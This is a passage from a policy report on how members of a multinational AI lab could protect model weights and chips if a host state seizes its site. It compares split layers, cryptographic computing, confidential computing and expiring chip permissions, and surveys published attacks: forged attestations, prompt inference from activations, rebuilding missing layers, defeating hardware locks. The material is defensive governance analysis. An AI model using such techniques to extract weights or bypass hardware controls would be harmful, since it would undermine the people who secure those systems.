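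If the same fraction applied to a joint lab, the warning time would be much shorter. If the lab trained its model in four months, a host with a third of the chips would need a year to train it from scratch, but less than two and a half months at a fifth of the compute. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment used a tiny model and the attacker could keep querying the original, whereas a host loses that access when it seizes the site. But the host could prepare by recording what its site sends to the other countries and what comes back, and later use the records to train substitutes for their layers.

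The host might also manage without some of the layers. In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of the layers from several open models, mostly later ones, and retrained the models briefly, with little damage to their performance on question-answering tests. A host with more than half of the layers, including the early ones, might therefore have a usable model. A third of the layers is probably much less useful, and a sixth less still, but splitting the model among six countries would reduce the speed to about 4 tokens a second. The members should also count likely allies as one host, since two hosts with a third each would together have two thirds.

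*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a defense against someone who collects a model's layers gradually. The holders regularly change their layers in ways that cancel out. For example, one country could double the numbers it sends while the next halves the weights that receive them. The model gives the same answers, but layers stolen in January no longer work with layers stolen in June. In tests on models with around a billion weights, 10,000 such changes did not affect performance, and the extra traffic and memory were negligible. The defense does not stop a host that seizes its own layers and trains replacements for the rest.

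Splitting the layers also does little to keep prompts or training text private. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) shows that a participant can work out users' prompts from the numbers that pass between stages. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) shows that a participant can recover training text in a similar way. For two of the models tested, the recovered text scored between 0.80 and 0.98 on a measure of word overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. Members who use the model for diplomacy or defense should therefore assume that every host in the chain can read their prompts.

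A seizure would also leave the other countries without a third of the model. If each country held two of the three parts, any two countries could run the model and none could run it alone, but each host would start with two thirds of the layers. It would be safer to rely on the members' encrypted backups and unlock them only if a host leaves the chain.

### Computing on shares

In secure multi-party computation, the members run the model together on shares that look random. The simplest method is additive sharing, in which the shares add up to the secret. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes it for any number of parties. In a small example, two members store only the last two digits of every result. An input of 7 could become the shares 52 and 55, which add up to 107, stored as 07. A weight of 6 could become 81 and 25.

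Adding two shared numbers is easy because the members don't have to exchange anything. To add 7 and 6, member A adds its shares, 52 and 81, and drops the hundreds to get 33. Member B adds 55 and 25 to get 80. Those two results add up to 113, or 13 after dropping the hundreds.

Multiplying is harder. The product (52 + 55) × (81 + 25) contains the terms 52 × 25 and 55 × 81, and each of these combines a number that only A has with one that only B has. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comet*, explain the standard solution. Before the computation starts, the members receive shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c:

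| | Member A | Member B | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 52 | 55 | 7 |
| Weight | 81 | 25 | 6 |
| a | 40 | 72 | 12 |
| b | 66 | 65 | 31 |
| c = a × b | 19 | 53 | 72 |

They then multiply as follows:

1. Each member subtracts its share of a from its share of the input, and its share of b from its share of the weight. A gets 12 and 15, and B gets 83 and 60.
2. They send each other these results and add them up, which gives d = 12 + 83 = 95 and e = 15 + 60 = 75. Neither number reveals a secret, because a and b are random and the members use them only once.
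3. Each member calculates its share of c, plus d times its share of b, plus e times its share of a. B also adds d × e. A ends up with 89 and B with 53.
4. The two results add up to 142, or 42, which is 7 × 6.

Many systems rely on a trusted dealer to supply the random numbers. A dealer that kept a record of them could unmask the secrets from the members' messages, so a joint lab should not give that job to one country. The members can instead use further cryptography to generate the numbers together, though this takes longer.

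Step 2 makes the method slow. The computers can handle all the multiplications of one layer in a single exchange, but other operations, such as turning scores into percentages, need many. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) point out in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that these other operations take most of the time when the data is secret, whereas ordinary inference spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers.

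Distance adds to the delay. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports running BERT-base, a 2018 model with about 110 million weights, on two graphics processors in 1.15 seconds, and projects 9.9 seconds on a slower network with a 4-millisecond delay. The paper's formula implies about 1,100 rounds of messages. If each round took 40 milliseconds, the time for a single border crossing, the waiting alone would take about 45 seconds. Splitting the layers needs only three crossings per token, for a model thousands of times larger.

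### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without the key. In a toy version, the secret key is 101. To encrypt a 1, the owner adds a small even number and a multiple of 101 to it, such as 1 + 6 + 505 = 512 or 1 + 4 + 707 = 712. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0.

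A stranger can multiply 512 by 712 and get 364,544 without learning anything about the contents. The owner divides this by 101, gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, and reads the correct answer, 1 × 1 = 1. But if the stranger multiplies by 712 again, the remainder is 74, which is even, so the owner wrongly reads 0. The small numbers that hide the secret, called noise, have grown too large for the key. Real systems therefore have to refresh their encrypted numbers repeatedly, using a step called bootstrapping that takes a lot of computation.

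This would appeal to a joint lab because the host's chips would never hold anything readable, so a host that seized the machines would learn nothing from them. The members would split the key among themselves, and enough of them would have to cooperate to read each answer.

Most research on private language models, however, aims to protect users' prompts from the company that runs the model, so the weights stay unencrypted, as *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025) notes. A joint lab needs to hide the weights from the host, which takes more work. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more computation than other operations on encrypted data. A joint lab's model would therefore run more slowly than published speeds for homomorphic encryption suggest.

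### Measured speeds and the distance to the frontier

Recent work has brought both methods to models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Yan and colleagues split the weights and the inputs between two servers and saved time by skipping calculations that would probably give zero. Ma and colleagues used a faster kind of two-server computation that needs a lot of prepared key material. In September, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a run using homomorphic encryption on a single H100. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time by almost three quarters.

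| Source | Model and task | Time | Data moved | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, one token after a 512-token prompt | 7 minutes at 5 gigabits per second, 195 minutes at 100 megabits per second | 659 GB for 16 tokens | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, one pass over 64 tokens | 10.6 seconds | 160 GB of key material, usable once | Not by default |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, one pass over 128 tokens | 366 seconds on one H100 | Only the encrypted input and output | No |
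| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, one pass over 128 tokens | 94.5 seconds on one H100, 25.3 on eight | Only the encrypted input and output | No |

The times aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the protection differ. In their standard forms, only the slowest of the four systems hides the weights, and it took 7 minutes to produce one token on a fast connection.

Larger models are further out of reach. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems and found that the record for a conventional model with full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. They used published measurements to project how a model with 70 billion weights would perform. The fastest method would take about 115 seconds per token, so a 500-token answer would take about 16 hours. Each token would also use up about 1.4 terabytes of key material, which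 would take another 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. Other methods would take several minutes to several hours per token. Overall, they put the slowdown at roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times.

Even the low end of that range rules out frontier training. A thousandfold slowdown would stretch a four-month run to more than 300 years. The members could add chips instead, but they would need a thousand times as many.

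Progress has been fast, and part of the gap may close. *SecMoE* (2026) uses a model made of many "experts", only a few of which work on each token, so it could run a model 63 times larger in about 15 times as long. But *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that most tests of cryptographic inference still stop at models about the size of BERT, although these methods give the strongest guarantees of those it reviews.

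Most of those guarantees also hold only if every party follows the agreed procedure, and a host might well cheat during a seizure. Of the 62 systems, 55 protect only against parties that follow the procedure while trying to learn what they can, and only four are designed for a party that cheats. A cheating host could at least corrupt the answers, and in some systems it might also learn secrets. Stronger versions exist but are even slower.

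A cheaper idea is to protect only a small part of the system. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes this for a decentralized network that reasons with formal logic. Most of the work would run normally, but the part that chooses the next step of reasoning would exist only as shares on many machines, so there would be no complete file to steal. Goertzel concedes that an attacker could still watch the outputs and train an imitation, and that a single careless log file could expose everything. A large language model also may not have a small part that is so hard to replace. A host with 99% of the weights could probably train the remaining 1% quite cheaply.

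### Chips that keep secrets from their operator

Confidential computing relies on the chip as well as on mathematics. A protected processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it when it comes back. The key never leaves the processor, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Nvidia's H100 instead keeps unencrypted memory in the same sealed package as the processor, and encrypts data that travels to and from the rest of the computer.

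The members also need to know what software the chip is running, since a program could simply write the weights to a disk. They can check this by attestation, in which the chip gives a signed proof of what it has loaded:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret signing key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of its software, which changes if anyone alters even one character.
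3. A member abroad sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs this number together with the fingerprint.
4. The member checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software all the members have approved.
5. If they match, the member gives its consent to release the weights, which the chip decrypts inside its protected area.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses using the same technique to test models across borders. It could restrict a chip to code that both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. At a joint lab, the host's engineers could keep the machines running, but the other members would notice if they loaded a different program.

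Most of the measured slowdowns are small. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested language models on H100 chips and found that protection slowed typical requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues (2025) measured performance losses of 4 to 8% on the same chip. Protection can slow training on several chips much more. Jonghyun Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models on four protected Nvidia processors and found that each step took eight times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case, mainly because the chips had to encrypt so many exchanges. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links between chips in hardware, which Nvidia says causes almost no slowdown.

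Some designs protect only the main processor and leave most of the calculation to ordinary graphics chips, which are much faster. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports that a whole model ran 14 times slower inside a protected Intel processor than on an unprotected graphics chip. It ran 13 times slower on an ordinary processor, so the protection itself added only about 8% to the running time. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a system that keeps the user's text in a protected area while an unprotected graphics chip does most of the calculation. That suits a company with private prompts, but a host could copy the weights because they are unencrypted on the graphics chip. *SecureInfer* (2025) keeps selected parts of the model in the protected area and is almost as fast as an ordinary graphics chip, but a host would still get the other parts, as with Goertzel's idea.

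### What happened when researchers had the machines in their hands

In the fall of 2025, three research projects called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail used physical access to server processors to defeat confidential computing. Between them, they broke protections from both Intel and AMD. The equipment cost about $1,000 at most, far less than a government could spend. TEE.fail obtained secret keys that let a machine pass as a genuine protected one, and also undermined the proofs that come with Nvidia's protected AI chips.

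Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said physical controls at the site reduce the risk. These answers are reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, because the cloud company guards the building and would lose its customers if it attacked them. But at a joint lab, the host controls the building and is the attacker the members worry about.

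Forged proofs are especially dangerous because the members might not discover them until after a seizure, if ever. A host that had secretly extracted the signing key from one machine could show the members a perfect attestation from an unprotected computer. The members would then approve the release of the weights, which the host could save to disk. The chip maker's home state could forge a proof even more easily, by ordering the company to certify a false key. With American chips, the proof is therefore weakest when the United States is the host.

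Better hardware could help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The paper estimated in late 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Even then, the members would have to assume that a state with thousands of chips could sacrifice many of them while looking for a weakness.

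Confidential computing is still worth using because it makes secret copying harder. An engineer with an administrator's password could no longer copy the weights over the network. The host would have to tamper with the machines physically, which foreign staff on mixed shifts might notice.

### Comparing the options

| | Cost | Readiness | What a host that controls the building could get |
|---|---|---|---|
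| Layers in different countries | About 7 tokens a second per stream, and more memory | Standard inside data centers, little tested across borders | Its own layers, and probably the text that passes through |
| Secure multi-party computation | Roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, with gigabytes of traffic per token | Research systems up to 13 billion weights | Shares that look random, if it follows the procedure |
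| Homomorphic encryption | Thousands of times slower, and more with encrypted weights | Research systems around 8 billion weights, mostly with the weights unencrypted | Nothing readable, if the weights are encrypted too |
| Confidential computing | Less than 10% for most inference, sometimes much more for training | On sale now | Possibly all the weights, after a physical attack |

None of these arrangements prevents a host from stopping the machines on its soil. The cryptographic methods best protect the weights from the host, but they can't run a frontier model at a useful speed. They might suit a small model that handles a few very sensitive questions, if the members can wait for the answers.

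The members could split the frontier model's layers between countries and use confidential computing, with each country running its layers on protected chips. A host that broke the chips' protection would get only its own layers, and a host that hadn't broken it couldn't read the text being processed. The protection would add a few percent of overhead to inference, on top of the delay from splitting the layers. The weak point is that a host might be able to rebuild the missing layers. Researchers could test this now by giving a team a third of an open model and measuring how much computing it needs to replace the rest.

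## Disabling seized equipment and carrying on elsewhere

Splitting or sealing the model protects the weights, but a host that seizes the site still gets the chips. The members can try to make those chips useless to the host and continue the work at other sites. Geoffrey Forden, a former UN weapons inspection analyst, and Sir John Thomson, a retired British diplomat, developed the most detailed plan for a jointly owned plant that would stop working if its host seized it. They developed it between 2005 and 2009 for a uranium plant in Iran.

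### A plant that would break if Iran took it

In the mid-2000s, Western governments wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium, and Iran refused. Enrichment raises the share of uranium atoms that split easily, usually in fast-spinning tubes called centrifuges. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or, with more work, material for bombs. In *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements*, Thomson and Forden (2006) suggested a compromise in which Iran could have a large enrichment plant on its soil but would own and run it jointly with Western governments.

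*Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*, an article by the two men in The Forward, proposes that Iran, France, Germany and the United Kingdom form a partnership by treaty. Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment to the partnership and promise not to enrich uranium anywhere else. The partnership would lease about 50,000 modern centrifuges from Urenco and install them in batches, the first within months and the last after seven years or more. An early seizure would therefore have given Iran only part of the plant.

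Non-Iranians would make up the majority of every shift and hold the key management posts. Opaque boxes would cover the sensitive parts of the machines. Only Urenco's people could handle these parts on the Urenco machines, and only Iranians could handle them on the older Iranian machines, which the plant would use until the first Urenco batch was running.

The Urenco centrifuges would also have a self-destruct mechanism, which Forden and Thomson explained in a Jane's Intelligence Review article quoted by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2006) in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*. Urenco's T-21 centrifuge spins on a bottom bearing that is very hard to manufacture. Engineers might be able to make the bearing destroy itself whenever the rotor stopped. This would rarely matter in normal use, because operators keep the rotors running permanently. But Iran would have to stop them to rebuild the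 plant for bomb material, and would then need many years of development work to make the machines usable again. Alternatively, the mechanism could make the rotor smash into its casing.

The T-21 was 50 times as powerful as Iran's own machine, so the plan would have put much better equipment within Iran's reach. Lewis saw this as a safeguard too, because Iran would have more trouble repairing such a complex machine.

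A long power failure could have caused the mechanism to destroy the whole plant by accident. The bearing would also protect only against the kind of misuse its designers had in mind. Operators could still enrich uranium further by feeding the product through the same machines again, which doesn't require stopping the rotors.

### The argument over expropriation

In *The Iranian nuclear crisis*, Thomson (2007) conceded that Iran could forcibly seize the plant he and Forden had proposed, and should then, in principle, be able to make enough material for a bomb within months. But he thought this unlikely, because Iran would be taking the property of powerful governments and revealing that it wanted a bomb before it had one to protect itself with. Every state that had sought nuclear weapons had tried to finish them before anyone could react. A government determined to build a bomb would therefore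 do better to refuse the deal.

Thomson also answered the objection in a letter. According to Ingram's summary, he argued that the foreign staff would make secret work and expropriation harder, and that Iran would struggle to copy the boxed technology.

This is a good argument about a government that plans to cheat when it signs, but it is much weaker for one that signs honestly and changes its mind ten years later, which is the more likely danger in a joint lab. Thomson's reasoning also depends on the host being exposed to retaliation during the months between the seizure and the first bomb, and a host that seizes a working AI model has no such gap.

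In May 2025 the United States reportedly offered Iran a regional enrichment consortium. Nephew and Clawson (2025), in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, responded that negotiators should assume Iran could later seize every centrifuge on its soil, regardless of who ran the plant or what was in the contract. They added that foreign inspectors might become hostages. The same assumption would suit a joint lab, whose members should ask before choosing a site whether they could accept the host having everything in it.

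The Forden-Thomson plant was never built, so nobody knows whether the bearing would have worked or whether the threat of losing the machines would have deterred Iran. In *Best Option in a Bad Situation*, Lewis (2006) called multinational plants promising but doubted that Iran would accept this one.

### How Urenco keeps its technology from its hosts

Urenco has used a milder version of the same idea for decades. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, explain that a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), owns the centrifuge designs. In principle, each plant is a "black box" even to its operator, but a few regulators and construction workers do learn some of the secrets. At Urenco's New Mexico plant, which opened in 2010, ETC shared some design information with a small number of people at the US nuclear regulator and at Urenco's American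 subsidiary.

A treaty among France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom reinforces this. Under the UK government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), owning shares in ETC does not give anyone access to classified information. A committee of the four governments must agree unanimously before ETC's technology can go to another country. If a government withdraws, the secrecy rules continue to apply until the four agree on a replacement. A joint lab could adopt the same withdrawal rule for its weights and training methods.

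Secrecy did not stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from stealing centrifuge designs in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and those designs later reached Iran and Libya.

It is also less effective against a host that only wants to keep an existing plant running. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert report for the International Atomic Energy Agency, considered what would happen if one of Urenco's three founding countries left. Urenco designed its plants in the United Kingdom, made centrifuges in the Netherlands and did research in Germany. A departing country could keep running its plant but would struggle to build more centrifuges or restart research alone.

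A joint lab could divide its work in the same way, with chip maintenance in one country and training software in another. This alone would delay the host's next model much more than its use of the current one.

The experts also described a "breakout", in which the host declares an emergency, expels the foreign staff, leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and runs the plant without inspectors. They thought a joint plant offered better protection than a national one if it had mixed staff and the partners' work was intertwined. A breakout would alienate the partners and warn everyone else. The experts hoped this warning would come within the three months needed to respond. But the same report estimated that an enrichment plant might produce enough material for a bomb in as little as a few months, so even for uranium there was little time to spare.

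Britain's recent plans show another way around a joint plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) considers it unlikely that the Dutch and German partners would let a Urenco plant make military material. A separate British plant would be more practical, because Urenco's founding treaty bans outside commercial use of the technology but does not explicitly limit other uses. The host of a joint lab might similarly leave the shared site alone and use what its citizens had learned there to build a lab of its own.

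### From centrifuges to chips

The simplest way to disable a chip from abroad is to send it a command. Most servers already contain a small management processor that lets an administrator switch them off remotely, but the host can block the command by unplugging the network cable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that no stop signal is reliable, because the owner of a device controls what information reaches it.

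The paper's alternative is a permission that expires, so that the chip stops when it hears nothing. It would work roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the members.
2. The members check that the site is still under joint control. If enough of them agree, they sign the number together with a new limit, such as three days.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key from the factory. Because the random number is new each time, the host can't reuse an old permission.
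4. When the limit runs out, the chip stops or slows down.

Belfield describes a similar system in which a small processor on the chip needs a continuing signed certificate, which the supplier withholds if a batch of chips goes astray.

The limit can also be a number of calculations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes giving each chip a budget of calculations, after which its users must apply for more. The host then gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

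Even a short permission lets a host do a lot of computing. In three days, 500,000 H100 equivalents running at 40% of their top speed can perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates for the whole training of Grok 4.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND proposal in which chips would fall back to 1% of their performance after the permission expires. At a site as large as Colossus 2, that would still equal almost 15,000 H100s, nearly as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. A joint lab should therefore ask for chips that stop completely.

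The slowest method is to cut off the host's outside supply of firmware and parts. Nvidia's chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a host can't easily write its own. But a seized cluster could run for years on its old firmware and salvaged parts. After Iran's revolution, the United States stopped supplying parts for the 79 F-14 fighters it had delivered, but Iran kept some of them flying for more than four decades.

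### What exists in 2026

Companies can already disable other kinds of machines remotely. In 2022 Russian soldiers took nearly $5 million worth of farm equipment from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it reached Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away, but the thieves couldn't start it because it had been locked remotely. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely shut down its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

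The tools sold so far for AI chips can monitor the chips but not disable them. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. A year later, the company began requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run it for verification and to accept on-site checks, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) links the stricter policy to alleged chip smuggling.

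The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on chips. In March 2026, an industry group that includes Nvidia called the requirements potentially infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia's representatives privately told a congressman the company could meet them. Location checks help against smugglers but wouldn't help much after a seizure, because everyone would already know where the chips were.

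The closest product to an expiring permission is Intel On Demand, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions as a commercial precedent. It lets customers pay to unlock features already built into a processor. No major AI chip is known to have a lock that foreign governments could let expire.

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | Effect on a seized site |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and location checks | On sale, and compulsory for some of Nvidia's customers | None |
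| Shutdown command | Standard in servers | Works until the host cuts the connection |
| Expiring permission in software | Common in commercial software | Works until the host replaces the software |
| Expiring permission in the chip | Proposed for AI chips | Stops the chips if the lock holds |
| Signed firmware and outside spares | Standard | Slow decline over years |

New hardware would take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace the chips already in use. A joint lab that started buying chips in 2027 would therefore have to add a lock to ordinary ones, perhaps by using the kind of sealed secure processor that could also protect the weights.

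### How a host could defeat the lock

A lock that is separate from the chip is the easiest kind to defeat, because the host's engineers could remove it or move the chips to other machines. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to destroy the chip when opened, which would also make ordinary repairs riskier.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes putting the lock inside the chip instead. Thousands of small security blocks would sit among the circuits that do the calculations, and each block would disable the circuits around it unless it had a valid permission. Specialists can rewire individual spots on a chip, but the work is slow. If each chip had 1,000 blocks, a host would have to rewire 100 million spots to unlock 100,000 chips this way.

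A mistake in the design would be much more useful to the host, because every chip would share it. Engineers can find such mistakes in locks they have never seen. In 2022 a Polish workshop hired hackers because trains it had serviced would not start. The hackers found code that seemed to lock a train after it had stood for some time in a workshop run by a competitor of the manufacturer, Newag, and they got the trains running again. Newag denies installing such a lock.

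A host with plenty of other chips may not need to defeat the disabling mechanism. If the United States seized half of a project with 1,000,000 H100 equivalents and the seized chips stopped working, it would still have almost twice as much capacity as its six partners, based on the October 2025 figures. If it had copied the weights in time, it could also run the model on its other chips. Disabling the site would hurt a mid-sized host with few other chips much more.

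A switch is useless if the host seizes the site only to deny it to the others.

### False alarms, threats and hackers

An expiring permission can also stop a site that nobody has seized. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people in the United Kingdom for most of a day. Petrie suggests permissions that last several days, with satellite links or even couriers as a backup. These measures protect against broken cables, but the longer permissions also give a host more time to use seized equipment.

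False alarms are much more dangerous if the lock destroys equipment, because the members can restart a stopped chip by sending a new permission but can't restore a shattered rotor. A reversible lock therefore looks better for a joint lab, at least against outright seizure. The members would also be more willing to use it when the evidence was unclear.

A member could also threaten to use the switch, for example to win concessions in a trade dispute. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images for several days while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia.

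A host may also have the legal power to shut down a model. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut off models that cost at least $100 million to train. Companies could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill may be sensible safety policy, but it would give an American host a lawful way to stop a joint lab's model without seizing anything.

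In August 2025 Nvidia argued against building any kill switch into chips, writing that it would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. If chips depend on expiring permissions, a hacker could steal the members' signing keys and issue permissions to a host that had seized its site, or destroy all the keys and disable the chips forever. To guard against these attacks, Petrie proposes requiring several independent key holders, using different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping encrypted backups in several countries.

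### How many members should control the switch?

Suppose a lab has nine members and its permissions last one day. Each day, each member independently has a 1% chance of failing to renew because of a technical fault or a mistaken alarm.

| Signatures needed to renew | Members who can stop a site | Expected false stops per year | Partners a host needs to keep its site running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | Any 1 | 32 | 8 |
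| 8 of 9 | Any 2 | 1.3 | 7 |
| 7 of 9 | Any 3 | 0.03 | 6 |
| 6 of 9 | Any 4 | Almost none | 5 |
| 5 of 9 | Any 5 | Almost none | 4 |

A switch that any one member can use is the hardest for the host to block by threatening or bribing the other members. But it would stop the lab by accident every week or two, and any member could threaten to shut down the whole project unless the others met its demands.

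Requiring all nine signatures at every site would also let a host that had seized its own site shut down every data center outside its territory by withholding its signature. If the host had broken the lock on its own chips, it would then have the only working site.

Requiring six of nine signatures avoids this, because the other eight members could renew the permissions for their own sites without the host. Each site should also have its own keys, so that the members can stop one site and keep the others running. The weakness is that four governments have to refuse renewal to stop a seized site, and the host may persuade or frighten some members into renewing.

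The members could let each government, acting alone, pause a site for one day a year, after which the site would restart unless four members refused to renew. If all nine members used this right every year, the lab would lose nine days, or about 2.5% of its computing time. That loss seems reasonable if it lets a government stop a site while the members are still finding out what has happened.

### What to do on the day of a seizure

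The plan below is for a lab with nine members and 1,000,000 H100 equivalents, half of them in the host state. Permission to use the weights lasts one day, and permission to run the chips lasts three days. The times are rough estimates.

| Step | When it takes effect | What it gains for the other members |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to warning signs | Weeks or hours before the seizure, or not at all | Up to 2.5 days less use of the chips for the host |
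| Declare a seizure | Within 12 hours | Several days, compared with waiting for all governments to agree |
| Let permissions lapse | 1 day for weights, 3 days for chips | Months if the locks hold, days if they don't |
| Unlock copies of the weights | Within a day | The four months that training the model again would take |
| Use reserve capacity | Days to weeks | About 40 days in the example below |
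| Get staff out | Days, or much longer if the host detains them | Freedom to refuse the host's demands |
| Cut off supplies | Months to years | Little in the first year |

Warning signs could include troops near the site, refused visas for foreign engineers, a new emergency law, or unusual requests for spare parts and passwords. The members should agree on a list in advance and shorten both permissions to 12 hours if any of them appears. But they shouldn't count on having any warning. Egypt took over the Suez Canal Company's offices during a speech, and if Thomson was right that governments prefer to act before anyone can react, a sensible host would avoid giving any of these signs.

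Someone has to declare that a seizure has happened. The IAEA experts wanted agreements on joint plants to define a violation, name who would judge it and list how the partners could respond. A joint lab could keep an official on duty in each capital and require the foreign shift leaders to report every few hours with a private code. If the shift leaders missed two reports, the members would treat the site as seized until someone proved otherwise. Expiring permissions also help, because the chips will stop when the permissions run out, even if the governments are still arguing about what happened.

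The permission to use the weights lapses first, and the module at the site erases its key. If the host hasn't copied the weights by then, it has to train its own model. Training one would take the United States about 3.7 months without the seized chips and two and a half months with them. Even 3.7 months is far short of the year of warning that the 1946 plan for atomic plants assumed.

Meanwhile, the other members unlock an encrypted copy they already hold at home. They need six of the eight remaining key shares, which they could probably gather in a few hours. If the lab saves a new copy every day, they lose at most one day of training.

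They also need somewhere to run the model. Running it takes much less hardware than training it. If one copy needs 64 chips, as Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, a reserve of 10,000 chips could run about 150 copies. If the seizure came halfway through a four-month training run and left only half of the chips, the remaining two months of work would take four. A reserve of 250,000 H100 equivalents would cut this to about 2.7 months, or 40 days less.

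Keeping that reserve idle would tie up about $8 billion at Colossus 2's cost per unit of capacity. The members could instead pay commercial data centers for the right to take over some of their capacity in an emergency. They should choose data centers outside the host state and test the software there beforehand. Without a reserve or a second site, the members would have to wait about two years for a new site, even in the United States.

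The lab has to start getting staff out at the first warning sign, when it can send home everyone it doesn't need. It should instruct those who remain to leave peacefully and not to damage anything. They should also have no power to renew permissions, so the host has less to gain from threatening them. The host could still detain them to pressure their governments, as Iran did with the American embassy staff it held for 444 days. The members should decide beforehand whether they would ever renew a permission to get hostages released, because a host that expects them to give in has a reason to take hostages.

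The last step is to stop deliveries of new chips, spare parts and firmware. The suppliers' governments would have to cooperate, so the members should get their agreement before building the site. The host would hardly notice the lack of spare parts in the first months. The lack of new chips would hurt more, because the seized site would fall well behind the largest sites within a year or so.

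## Testing four published designs against a seizure

The emergency plan above assumes a lab with shared keys, switches, backup copies and spare chips. No published design has all of these. The four designs below range from a treaty body led by the United States to a private company with foreign shareholders. This section tests how well each would protect the other members in two cases. In the first, the largest host seizes its site in a crisis while the lab's best model is running there. In the second, a stronger state presses a small host into seizing its site.

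### Forethought's Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's proposal has nine founding members. Five are the countries in the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because chipmaking depends on them. The proposal puts half of the compute in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

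The kill switches in the data centers and shared control of the weights are meant specifically to stop the United States from taking over. If technically feasible, the project encrypts the weights and gives each founder a part, and two-thirds of the founders (six, if there are nine) must agree to unlock them.

| Group of founders | Members | Can unlock the weights? | Can block unlocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
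| United States alone | 1 | No | No |
| The four chip-supply countries | 4 | No | Yes |
| Five Eyes | 5 | No | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 8 | Yes | Yes |

The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights. It has only four Five Eyes allies, so it would also have to persuade Germany, Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea. The other eight founders could unlock the weights without the United States, even if two of them refused.

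The proposal doesn't specify whether the "parts" are shares of the weights or only of the key. If they are shares of the key, the partners also need encrypted copies of the weights outside the American data centers.

The kill switches are vaguer still. The leaders of all founding members would "have access to" them, which could mean three things:

- Any one leader can stop a site. This is the strongest protection against the United States, but the American president could then stop the half of the project that is abroad.
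- Some minimum number of leaders must act together. The protection then depends on the number, which the proposal doesn't give.
- All nine must act together. The United States could then veto the shutdown of a site it had just seized.

According to a footnote, the United States might not accept such switches, in which case each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its own. If the fractions followed investment, the eight partners would together own only 15% of the chips. Even if all of those chips were in the United States and the partners destroyed them, the host would lose less than a third of what it had seized.

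### What the draft treaty leaves out

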